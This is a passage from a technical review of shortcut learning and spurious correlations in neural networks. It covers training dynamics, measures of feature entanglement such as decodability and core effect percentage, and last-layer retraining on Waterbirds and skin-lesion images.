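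For a fixed λ, the minimising γs tends to ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)) as γc grows without limit. At λ = 0.95 this is 1.47, as the last rows of the table suggest. They incorrectly give the limit as 0. The corrected limit strengthens their explanation of why spurious weights persist. The core feature is also still slowed as γc grows, because the factor rises only from 4λ(1 − λ) to its square root, or from 0.19 to 0.44 at λ = 0.95.

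The ratio of γs to γc does tend to zero. With very long training, the weights in logistic regression approach the widest-margin direction, which gives the worst-placed example the largest possible margin for a given size of the weights. In this example, that direction gives the spurious feature no weight for any λ below 1. But the core weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, so ordinary training stops well before the limit.

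Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this effect of group sizes separately. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious signal that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. Then they repeated examples from the first copy. Repeating examples doesn't change the widest-margin direction, but it made the model trained by gradient descent rely more on the spurious signal.

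However, the preference for wide margins can make a model depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the core feature determines every label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this for a linear task in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. It can happen when the feature vector has other entries that fit the few minority examples, as the noise entries did in the whitening simulation. Puli and colleagues propose losses that favour equal margins for all examples. In the two-weight example, the margins γc + γs and γc − γs are equal only if γs is zero, so equal margins would remove the spurious weight without any group labels.

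### Separate groups of neurons

In the calculation, the two features are separate inputs to the last layer. The hidden neurons in the bit experiments did divide this way. Some developed large weights on the spurious bits early in training and kept them. Others had no such early growth and later developed large weights on the core bits. Qiu and colleagues found the same division in a four-layer network, where the core neurons of one layer took their input mainly from the core neurons of the layer below.

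Part of the theory explains why spurious neurons do not become core neurons. Suppose a neuron's weight on each spurious bit is larger than all its core weights together, and the rest of the network already predicts the core function with the same confidence on every input. The spurious bits then determine whether the neuron is active, and the average gradient on its core weights is exactly zero. Such neurons also take up capacity, so a small network may have too few neurons left to learn the core function.

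Because photographs have no separate core and spurious bits to inspect, Qiu and colleagues fitted one last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious feature. They then counted the entries of the feature vector with weights above a small threshold.

| Dataset | Entries used for core | Entries used for spurious | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
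| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

Removing the shared entries barely affected either classifier on Dominoes, but on Waterbirds it lowered the core score from 0.83 to 0.78. Qiu and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the last layer's inputs are disentangled.

The counts do not show that training keeps the features apart, because the overlap is no smaller than expected by chance in any of the three datasets. Two random selections of 135 and 72 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 entries would share about five, and the Waterbirds classifiers shared six. The expected overlap by chance is about three for Dominoes, and about ten for CelebA if the vector has the same length. An entry that a classifier selects may also respond to both features.

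The effect of retraining on the last layer is clearer. The table shows the average last-layer weights of core and spurious neurons in the bit experiments.

| Last layer | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

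Refitting on balanced data brought the spurious weights almost to zero, as the calculation predicts. The core weights fell too, so the relevant measure is the ratio of core to spurious weights. In the parity case, this ratio rose from 1.6 to 57 after refitting on balanced data, but only to 3.6 after refitting on biased data. Refitting helped most early in training, when the core weight is small and the best spurious weight is large.

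### Do spurious neurons always persist?

Qiu and colleagues could still decode the spurious function from the network after long training when λ was high, even with a penalty on the weights. When λ was around 0.6, it faded as the network learned the core function.

The persistence of the spurious feature also depends on the optimiser. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on staircase data of this kind, made up of 50-bit strings. When they refitted the last layer to predict the spurious bit, its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with that bit for the SGD network but only 0.36 for the Adam network, which had also learned more of the core function.

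The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on parity data with λ = 0.9 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.75. Accuracy on balanced data rose with the learning rate and ranged from 55.3% to 85.7%. The range was wider for a ResNet-50 on pairs of handwritten digits, from 42.0% to 95.7%.

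The proposed explanation is that large steps make the weights and scores grow quickly, so a network that has so far learned only the spurious feature becomes very confident in it. At λ = 0.95, the best spurious score is 2.9, where the gradients from majority and minority examples cancel. If the score overshoots to 6, the majority examples have almost no loss left and the minority examples contribute about 95% of the gradient, which pushes the score back down. With small steps, the score overshoots less, and the network can keep the spurious feature while it memorises the minority examples.

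Barsbey and colleagues also classified the neurons of a smaller network, a ResNet-18, by whether they responded more to a digit's shape or to its colour, the spurious feature. At the high learning rate, nearly all the neurons that favoured shape after about ten steps still did at the end, but those that favoured colour often changed. They point out that this contradicts the stable spurious subnetwork that Qiu and colleagues assume. Qiu and colleagues' experiments on bits used a learning rate of 0.0001, so the two findings may apply to different training conditions.

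### When early errors mislead

Several methods for correcting bias without group labels depend on the order in which a network learns features. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a network briefly, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely minority examples, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. This works if the network learns the spurious feature before the core one.

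Parity data have such a period because the short parity has a far larger gradient. Staircase data may not, because both functions begin with a single bit that is easy to learn. For a core staircase of 14 bits and a spurious one of 10, with λ = 0.9, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues give correlations with the label of about 0.21 for the first core bit and about 0.20 for the first spurious bit. The network therefore starts to learn both functions at once, and its early errors reflect both.

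Qiu and colleagues tested several of these methods on this staircase with 60,000 training examples. They also made a harder version of Dominoes, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the spurious one. They scored each method's selection by the *Jaccard index*, the number of examples in both the selection and the true minority group divided by the number in either. The index never reached 0.5 on either dataset, although the methods found minority examples well on parity data. The table shows the final core correlations.

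| Training | Hard staircase | Hard Dominoes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced data | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Standard training | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Debiasing methods without group labels | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| Standard training, last layer refitted on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The debiasing methods did worse than no correction, presumably because they gave extra weight to many examples that were merely difficult. A negative correlation means the network was wrong more often than right.

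Refitting the last layer helped on both datasets, but closed less than a third of the gap to balanced training on the staircase and about half of it on Dominoes. The rest of the gap comes from the encoder. The standard benchmarks, whose spurious features are very simple, may therefore make early-error methods look more effective than they are, and perhaps last-layer retraining too.

### From assumptions to a proof

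The theory of Qiu and colleagues covers only parities and combines separate analyses of three stages of training. For the first stage, they prove that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time learns a spurious parity much shorter than the core one. For the second, they assume that part of the network has reached the best spurious predictor while the rest still outputs roughly zero. For the last, they assume two separate subnetworks, a spurious one that stays at its best value and a core one that responds with equal strength to every input. The experiments suggested these assumptions, but the theory does not derive them. The two features also occupy different bits, so they are not mixed in the input, whereas in MultiNLI removing a negation word can change what the sentence means.

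LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow training from beginning to end without assuming separate subnetworks. They analyse a two-layer network in which ordinary SGD trains both layers together on fresh examples. Each input has d bits. The label is the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the first two, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, and neither bit alone gives any information about it. The third bit is the spurious feature and agrees with the label with probability λ. (The paper uses λ for the share of minority examples, which is 1 − λ here.)

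The theorem covers very strong correlations, where the share of minority examples shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. It also sets conditions on the network's width, starting weights, learning rate η and batch size. Under these conditions, after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples. Glasgow (2024) had already shown that this many steps are enough to learn XOR when there is no spurious bit.

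Training passes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** Each hidden neuron has a weight on the spurious bit and an output weight. In a very short time, the two come to have the same sign.
2. **Rapid growth.** The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The core weights can grow at a similar relative rate, but the signal that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer equals the spurious bit on almost every input.
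3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples have large margins and so contribute little gradient. The spurious weights grow more slowly but do not shrink, while the growth of the core weights falls exponentially as the margins increase.

In the third phase, each step changes a neuron's spurious weight w approximately in proportion to

η · w · (λ − φ(γ̄))

where γ̄ is the average size of the margins. Growth stops when φ(γ̄) = λ, or γ̄ = ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is the same value as the best spurious predictor in the parity model. Under the theorem's conditions, the minority group is so small that the network does not reach this point in the time considered. If λ stays fixed as d grows, the network can pass it. The spurious weights then shrink, the suppression weakens, and the core weights have a chance to grow.

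Simulations with 100 bits and ten hidden neurons showed both outcomes. With 10% minority examples, the core weights remained suppressed during the run shown. With a larger minority group, several neurons learned the XOR function after about 500 steps. These neurons had small spurious weights, while the others kept large ones, so the neurons split into two groups, much as in the bit experiments of Qiu and colleagues.

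For a single idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculate how fast the core weight grows once the spurious weight has settled. The rate is 2λ(1 − λ) · ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is about 0.28 at λ = 0.95 and 0.09 at λ = 0.99. At the higher correlation, the core feature therefore takes roughly three times as long to overtake the spurious one.

The fault lies in a different part of the network in each of the two outcomes. Under the theorem's conditions, the spurious weight is so large that the spurious bit alone determines whether a hidden neuron is active on a typical input. For each value of that bit, the hidden layer's output is then a linear function of the input, and no linear last layer can compute XOR from it. The encoder has not learned the core feature, so refitting the last layer on balanced data would achieve almost nothing.

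In the simulations with more minority examples, some neurons do carry the core feature, and a new last layer could give them more weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar see this division as support for the assumption behind deep feature reweighting, but they have not proved that it must arise. Their argument for the third phase requires the margins within each group to stay close to a common value, and in the simulations this fails when the minority group is larger.

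## What does it mean for features to be entangled, and how is it measured?

When core and spurious features are in separate neurons, as in the experiments on bits, a last layer can keep one set and drop the other. In a network trained on photographs, a single neuron may respond to both. Whether this is harmful depends on how the encoder mixes the two. Researchers use "entanglement" for at least four kinds of mixing, and a last layer can completely undo some of them.

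### Four ways to mix two features

As in the toy example, let c stand for the bird and s for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. A simple model of the feature vector, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use throughout their survey, is a sum of directions:

e(x) = c·u + s·v + ξ

Here u is the direction that encodes the bird, v is the direction that encodes the background, and ξ is everything else. A last layer with weights w then produces the score

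w·e(x) = (w·u)c + (w·v)s + w·ξ

Shi and colleagues call the three parts signal, cross-talk and residual. The last layer ignores the background when w·v is zero.

A neuron, meaning one entry of the feature vector, is mixed if u and v are both non-zero in that entry. Suppose two neurons have the values c − s and c + s, where c is the value of the bird feature and s is that of the background. Each neuron responds to both features with equal strength, but adding the two cancels the background and leaves 2c. Apart from a change of scale, this vector is (c, s) rotated by 45°. Shi and colleagues use such a rotation to show that mixed neurons can result from the choice of coordinates alone. The rotation keeps u and v at right angles and loses no information.

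**Overlapping directions.** If the bird's direction u and the background's direction v are not at right angles, a change in the background also shifts the network's vector along u. Some overlap is unavoidable in *superposition*, when a network represents more features than its vector has entries. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that a linear map that separates the features by preserving u and removing v must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between u and v. This factor is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99, and at ρ = 1 no such map exists. Any noise along the stretched directions grows by the same factor.

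The last convolutional layer of an image network produces *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record how strongly a neuron responds at each place in the picture. A ResNet then replaces each map with its average, a step called *global average pooling*, and these averages form the feature vector. Chew and Wang found on Dominoes that a single map often responded to both halves of the picture, while each location in the map responded almost entirely to one half. If the map's value is s at the top and c at the bottom, its average is (c + s)/2, and the last layer receives only this average.

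Chew and Wang trace entanglement largely to this step. However, averaging alone does not make the features inseparable. If the first map averages to (c + s)/2 and a second averages to (c + 2s)/2, doubling the first average and subtracting the second gives c/2, which no longer depends on s. The features become inseparable only if all the maps mix them in the same proportion, or if noise hides the differences between the maps. In coloured digits, shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so averaging has little spatial separation to remove.

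**Nonlinear mixing.** Suppose the entries are c·s and s. Their product is c, because s² = 1, but no weighted sum of them equals c, as in the XOR problem. In the toy example, no last layer could correct the single number c + 2s, but a nonlinear decoder could identify the bird from it because each of the four groups gives a different value. With c + s, even a nonlinear decoder fails, because a waterbird on land and a landbird on water both give zero.

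### When the last layer can cancel the background

Now suppose the entries are z₁ = c + s and z₂ = s. The first neuron mixes the features, and the second responds only to the background. A last layer with weights (1, −1) computes (c + s) − s = c, so it recovers the bird feature exactly despite the mixing.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse the same example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Statisticians call an entry like z₂ a *suppressor variable*. On balanced data, such a variable carries no information about the label by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing unwanted variation from another entry.

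A large weight on a background neuron is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on the background. Swapping the background changes z₁ and z₂ by the same amount, so the score does not change. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the general point that the output does not respond to a suppressor variable that the weights cancel. Deleting z₂ to remove the bias would be a mistake, because the remaining score, c + s, is zero for every bird on the wrong background.

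Exact cancellation requires a clean copy of the background. Let z₂ = s + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of c and s. In balanced data c and s are independent, so the mean squared error of the score as a prediction of c is

(1 − w₁)² + (w₁ + w₂)² + σ²w₂²

The first term is the error in the core coefficient, the second is the leftover background, and the third is the noise that z₂ brings in. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

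w₁ = (1 + σ²)/(1 + 2σ²) and w₂ = −1/(1 + 2σ²)

The background s has a coefficient of w₁ + w₂ = σ²/(1 + 2σ²). At σ² = 1, the score is ⅔c + ⅓s − ⅓ε. A last layer fitted to unlimited, perfectly balanced data still uses this spurious feature, because cancelling it fully would add too much noise. The table gives the weights and the resulting accuracies for normally distributed noise.

| σ² | w₁ (coefficient of c) | w₂ | Coefficient of s | Accuracy, bird matches background | Accuracy, bird does not match |
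|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.44 | over 99.9% | 69.1% |

In this example, the poor accuracy in the last column comes from noise in the encoder, not from the leftover background. The noise limits accuracy in the worst groups. At σ² = 1, the weights (1, −1), which cancel the background exactly, give 84.1% accuracy in every group, but they remove the gap only by lowering accuracy in the better groups.

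The result changes if the background is stronger in the mixed neuron. Let z₁ = c + 2s and keep σ² = 1. The least-squares weights are then (⅓, −⅓) and the score is (c + s − ε)/3. Accuracy is 97.7% when the bird matches its background and 50% when it doesn't. Weights of (1, −2) would cancel the background exactly and give 69.1% accuracy in every group. The balanced fit is 19 points less accurate than this in the worst groups because it minimises the average error, which is lower when some background remains in the score. The weights depend on the loss, but the same trade-off arises with logistic regression.

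### Few examples and a penalty on the weights

In practice, the last layer must learn the cancelling weights from small samples, such as the 532 balanced images that deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues had only 240 for their skin-lesion network, whose feature vector has 2,048 entries. Chew and Wang used 1,000 images for a 512-entry feature vector, but their Dominoes dataset has ten labels and ten digits, which leaves about ten images for each combination.

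If the background is spread over hundreds of entries, cancelling it requires many accurate weights, and small errors in those weights leave some background behind. Once the fit has separated the examples by accidental patterns, little training error remains to move the weights towards values that cancel the background.

The ℓ1 penalty, which DFR needs to prevent this kind of overfitting, works against cancellation too. Take the noiseless example, z₁ = c + s and z₂ = s, and minimise half the mean squared error plus α(|w₁| + |w₂|). For α up to ⅓, the solution is

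w₁ = 1 − 2α and w₂ = −(1 − 3α)

The coefficient of s is then α. At α = ⅓, the weight on z₂ reaches zero and the score is (c + s)/3. Because the penalty has removed the pure background neuron, the classifier depends on the background as much as on the bird.

For this reason, a last layer with few non-zero weights may still rely on the spurious feature. After last-layer retraining, Le and colleagues found that 96% of the weights were zero in the skin-lesion network and 65% in the Waterbirds network. They took this to mean that DFR had identified many irrelevant features and eliminated their effect. But some of the entries given zero weight could have helped cancel the spurious feature in other entries.

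The penalty is most harmful when the cancelling signal is weak. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general weights. If z₁ = a₁c + d₁s and z₂ = d₂s, the weights (1/a₁, −d₁/(a₁d₂)) cancel s exactly. With a₁ = d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.1, the second weight is −10, and the penalty on it is ten times as large as in the first example. DFR avoids this problem by rescaling every entry to the same standard deviation, but if the weak entry is noisy, rescaling also enlarges the noise.

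### Decoding each feature

The most common measure is *linear decodability*, which extends core decodability to the spurious feature. Researchers fit one linear classifier to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious feature. Linear classifiers can predict both features well on Waterbirds, so *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) hypothesises that the mixing is linear and that a linear transformation could reverse it.

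Encoders can mix features differently and still have the same decodability scores. For example, both features can be decoded with 100% accuracy from (c, s), (c − s, c + s) or (c + s, s). Encoders with the same scores can therefore differ in how easy it is to learn the right weights from a small, noisy sample.

Low decodability does not prove that a feature is absent, either. Samanta and colleagues trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them. They then suppressed the output for one feature and trained only the other outputs. Afterward, a linear classifier could barely detect the suppressed feature. It scored an example with the feature above one without it 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier built from decision trees did so 72% of the time, but adding a little noise reduced that to chance as well, so the remaining trace was faint. Because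 a network's last layer is linear, the linear classifier's result is still the relevant one for that layer.

Studies of language networks confirm that a network does not necessarily use information that can be accurately decoded from it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows that classifiers can recover a linguistic property from a language network even when that property does not help with the network's task. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that useful information can also go unused. When a language model had given the wrong answer, a linear classifier read the correct one from its final layer with 73.9% accuracy.

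The classifier may also be using a different feature from the one it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that seems to detect a word's grammatical category but may only recognise the word. Balancing the groups keeps the classifier from confusing the background with the bird, but it could still confuse the background with, say, the overall colour of the picture.

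Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Decoding supports claims at the lowest two levels, which are that the information is present and that a given type of decoder can recover it accurately. The claim that a network uses a feature is at the fifth level and requires intervening on the feature.

### Tracing a neuron to parts of the picture

To find out what individual neurons respond to, researchers can divide each neuron's response among the pixels of the picture. Darbinyan and colleagues did this with *integrated gradients*, which adds up a neuron's sensitivity to each pixel as the picture changes from a blank image to the real one. They used an outline of the bird to separate bird pixels from background pixels. For neuron i and picture x, their score is

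sᵢ(x) = (average |attribution| over bird pixels) − (average |attribution| over background pixels)

They average this over the training set and call the score "spuriousness", though a high value means the neuron responds mainly to the bird.

The score compares averages, so it favours small objects. Suppose the bird covers 20% of the picture, with an average attribution of 0.3 on its pixels and 0.1 elsewhere. The score is +0.2, which suggests that the neuron responds mainly to the bird, but the background contributes more in total (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, compared with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Taking absolute values also hides whether a region raises or lowers the neuron's response.

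Darbinyan and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are the right unit of analysis. They chose the neurons with the highest scores, fitted a linear classifier to them, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the feature vector. A rotation preserves all the information a linear layer could use from the full vector, so if selecting neurons works better before the rotation, the features must line up with individual neurons to some extent. This was true of two of the three encoders tested.

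Chew and Wang use a simpler measure on Dominoes, the *core activation percentage*, which is the share of a feature map's activation in the half that shows the core feature. Position in a map only roughly indicates which feature produced the activation, because each location in a deep layer can draw on a large part of the picture. All such measures also require the two features to be in different places. An outline can't separate hair colour from sex in a photograph of a face, because many cues to a person's sex, including hairstyle, lie in the same region.

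Maps of single neurons are also easy to over-interpret. Le and colleagues relied on such maps and do not rule out that they are inaccurate. Shi and colleagues report that earlier researchers found coherent patterns about as often in the examples that most activate a random direction as in those that most activate a trained neuron.

### Comparing the weights used for each feature

Qiu and colleagues counted the entries shared by their core and spurious classifiers. The result depends on the threshold for counting a weight, which was 0.01 for Waterbirds and CelebA and 0.05 for Dominoes.

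A more basic problem is that a weight shows how a classifier uses an entry, which can differ from what the entry encodes. For the vector (c + s, s), the core classifier has weights (1, −1) and the spurious classifier has weights (0, 1). Only the second entry has nonzero weight in both, so it counts as shared even though it responds only to the background. The first entry mixes the two features but does not count as shared, because the spurious classifier gives it zero weight.

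The fitting procedure can create overlap that isn't in the encoder. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a classifier trained to detect one concept may put weight on unrelated features, even when the encoder stores the concept and those features in separate entries and using them doesn't improve accuracy.

The directions u and v avoid some of these problems. In the additive model with balanced data, u is half the difference between the average feature vectors of waterbirds and landbirds, and v is half the difference between the averages for water and land backgrounds. For (c + s, s), this gives u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Both are nonzero in the first entry, so that entry is correctly identified as the mixed one. The angle between u and v is 45°.

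### The core effect percentage

The *core effect percentage* (CEP) of Chew and Wang comes from changing the picture itself. They replace the core part with that of another example, leave the rest alone, and record how far some quantity f in the network moves. Then they do the same with the spurious part:

E_core(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different core part)‖₁

E_spu(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different spurious part)‖₁

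CEP = average over x of E_core(x) / (E_core(x) + E_spu(x)) × 100%

The bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute changes over all the numbers in f. The quantity f can be a location in a feature map, a whole map, an entry of the feature vector, or the network's output. A value near 100% means that f depends on the core part, and a value near 0% means that it depends on the spurious part. A value near 50% means that it depends on both.

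In the noisy example at σ² = 1, the score is ⅔c + ⅓s − ⅓ε. If we hold the noise fixed, replacing a waterbird with a landbird changes the score by 4/3, and replacing water with land changes it by 2/3. The CEP of the output is therefore (4/3)/(4/3 + 2/3), or 67%.

At the output, CEP measures how much the network uses a feature, which decoding cannot measure. CEP is much harder to interpret for single entries. The table compares four encoders on balanced data without noise. The third column lists the entries with non-zero weights in both the core and the spurious classifier.

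| Entries of the feature vector | Can a linear layer recover c? | Shared entries | CEP of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and s | Yes | None | 100%, 0% |
| c − s and c + s | Yes | Both | 50%, 50% |
| c + s and s | Yes | s | 50%, 0% |
| c·s and s | No | None | 50%, 0% |

The last two encoders have identical CEP values, but a linear layer can recover the bird perfectly from one and not at all from the other. The weight comparison fails differently, giving the unusable encoder the same result as the perfectly separated one. Both measures indicate complete entanglement in the second encoder, yet adding its two entries removes the background. The entries near 50% that Chew and Wang find therefore show that neurons are mixed, but only the CEP of the retrained output shows that the last layer failed to cancel the background.

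Even at the output, CEP does not measure error. A score of 3c + 2s has a CEP of 60% but classifies every bird correctly. The core effect also includes changes unrelated to the label, such as the difference between two pictures of the same kind of bird. In practice, the maximum CEP is somewhat below 100%. A network that Chew and Wang trained without any spurious correlation had a CEP of 95.6%.

Averaging percentages gives every picture the same influence, however little its score moves. If one picture has effects of 3 and 1 and another has effects of 0.1 and 0.3, the first effect makes up 75% of the total in one and 25% in the other, so the CEP is 50%. Adding up the effects across pictures first would give about 70%. The measure also requires pictures whose parts can be swapped cleanly. This is easy with Dominoes and feasible with birds pasted onto backgrounds, but there is no simple way to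 change the sex of a photographed face without changing the hair.

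## Are core and spurious features carried by the same neurons?

In the experiments on strings of bits, separate groups of neurons carried the core and spurious features. In networks trained on photographs, some neurons respond mainly to one feature and others respond to both, in proportions that differ between architectures. But in the pretrained encoders that researchers have tested on Waterbirds, a linear map can undo most of the mixing.

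### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le and colleagues applied deep feature reweighting (DFR) to their skin-lesion network, a ResNet-50 trained on images in which only benign lesions have a coloured patch. They fitted the new last layer on 60 images from each of the four groups. Since no real malignant case has a patch, they pasted patches into 60 malignant images to make the fourth group. The table shows test accuracy before and after DFR.

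| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, which is malignant lesions without a patch. Accuracy on that group rose 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. Mean accuracy across the two groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so on these lesions the new layer mostly traded missed cancers for false alarms. A clinic may well prefer that trade, but it isn't good evidence that the network now relies on better features. Malignant cases are also rare in the training images, so balancing the classes would by itself make the network more likely to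 classify a lesion as malignant.

After retraining, a patch raised accuracy by 18 points on benign lesions and 13 on malignant ones, whereas a classifier that ignored patches should do about equally well with and without them. One possible reason is that the patches on malignant lesions are all pasted and those on benign lesions are all real. If the encoder's features differ between the two kinds, the new layer could use signs of pasting to predict malignancy.

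To see what the last layer relied on, Le and colleagues drew *class activation maps*. Each map is the sum of the neurons' feature maps, weighted by their last-layer weights, and shows how much each part of the picture contributes to the score. In the three examples they show, all benign lesions pictured with a patch, retraining moved the highest values towards the lesion, but the patch still contributed in two of them.

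They then looked at the feature maps of single neurons and found three types:

- **Spurious only.** These neurons responded to the patch, or to something else unrelated to the lesion such as the surrounding skin or the edge of the picture. Le and colleagues found them among the neurons to which DFR had given zero weight.
- **Core only.** These responded to the lesion even when a patch was present. They were among the neurons with the largest weights after retraining.
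- **Mixed.** These responded to the centre of the lesion in pictures without a patch, but switched to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of them with large weights.

The study gives examples of each type but no counts. The share of zero weights, 96%, is a poor substitute because a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty generally has no more nonzero weights than training examples. With 240 images, at least 88% of the 2,048 weights would therefore be zero whatever the neurons responded to.

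A large weight on a mixed neuron also does not prove that the output depends on the patch, because other neurons may cancel that part of its response. The class activation maps are better evidence because they add up the neurons' signed contributions, but there are only three of them. Le and colleagues warn that activation maps may not be accurate enough and that their findings on skin lesions may not extend to other data. They also leave open whether logistic regression chose the neurons badly or the encoder had not learned the core features well enough.

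*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores how strongly each neuron depends on the spurious feature instead of inspecting examples. Convolutional networks had some neurons that encoded only spurious features and others that mixed spurious and core features, but vision transformers had no clear set of spurious-only neurons.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) represents a bias in medical images, such as a plaster on the skin, by a direction rather than a single neuron, because several neurons may represent the same concept and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Each picture is scored by how far its activations point in that direction. Directions can also be entangled. Pahde and colleagues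 note that in melanoma detection, the colour patterns that indicate disease may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

### Dropping the background neurons

If separate neurons carried the bird and the background, deleting the background neurons would remove the bias. Darbinyan and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with three pretrained encoders that they did not train further on that dataset: an ImageNet ResNet-50 (2,048 neurons in its feature vector), RegNetY, a larger convolutional network (7,392), and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures (768). They ranked the neurons by how much more strongly they responded to bird pixels than to background pixels, kept the top ones, and fitted a linear classifier without a regularization penalty on the biased training set. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with the number of neurons kept in brackets.

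| Input to the linear classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Top bird neurons | 67.7% (100) | 88.0% (350) | 79.8% (100) |
| Top entries after a random rotation | 55.8% (300) | 85.6% (350) | 76.6% (100) |
| Core part of a linear autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 principal components of the core part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
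| All neurons, fitted on data without the correlation | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Discarding 95% of ResNet-50's neurons raised its worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points, and selections of up to about 260 neurons beat the full set. RegNetY gained 4.5 points. DINOv2 lost almost nine points with 100 neurons, and with 700 it did no better than with all 768. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's neurons are most likely neither purely spurious nor purely free of the background, noting that their scores vary less than those of ResNet-50's neurons.

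The random rotation is a control because it mixes the neurons without losing information. After the rotation, ResNet-50's gain disappeared. RegNetY kept about two points of its gain, possibly because a classifier with 350 weights overfits less than one with 7,392 when trained on only 4,795 images. RegNetY's scores with and without the rotation also differ by little more than the variation between resampled training sets.

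Even in the convolutional networks, features don't match single neurons closely enough for deleting neurons to work well. In ResNet-50, selecting neurons closed only about a third of the gap to a classifier fitted on data without the spurious correlation.

DINOv2 may differ because of how it produces its feature vector. In ResNet-50 and RegNetY, an activation function acts on each entry separately, setting negative values to zero before the averaging. Darbinyan and colleagues list such functions among the operations that favour single neurons over arbitrary directions. A vision transformer's feature vector comes from a running sum that every layer adds to, with no such function at the end. But DINOv2 also learned without labels, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

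### Separating the features with a linear map

Darbinyan and colleagues next looked for a better set of directions. They trained a *linear autoencoder*, a pair of linear maps of which the first recodes the feature vector z and the second reconstructs z from the new code. The code has three parts: z_core, from which a linear layer must predict the bird; z_spu, from which another must predict the background; and a remainder that only helps with the reconstruction. Training minimises

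(error in predicting the bird) + (error in predicting the background) + 10·‖ẑ − z‖ + 50·HSIC(z_core, z_spu)

where ẑ is the reconstruction and HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when two quantities are independent. In the original training set the bird and background are themselves dependent, so a penalty on dependence would push useful information about the bird out of z_core. To avoid this, Darbinyan and colleagues repeat examples until every group is equally common. The method therefore needs a group label for every training image, though it doesn't need outlines of the birds.

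A classifier that used only z_core, which has 128 entries for ResNet-50, reached 78.7% accuracy in the worst group. Keeping only the 20 *principal components* of z_core, the directions in which it varies most, raised this to 81.7%. The rationale is that the encoder has to shrink the background directions to keep them out of z_core, so most of the remaining variation should come from the bird. The same step lowered accuracy for all three encoders (to 51.3% for ResNet-50) when applied to the original feature vector, because that vector's directions of greatest variation usually include the background.

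The success of a linear map shows what kind of mixing the encoder does. Let A be the matrix that turns z into z_core, and w the weights of the classifier on top. The score is then

w·(Az) = (Aᵀw)·z

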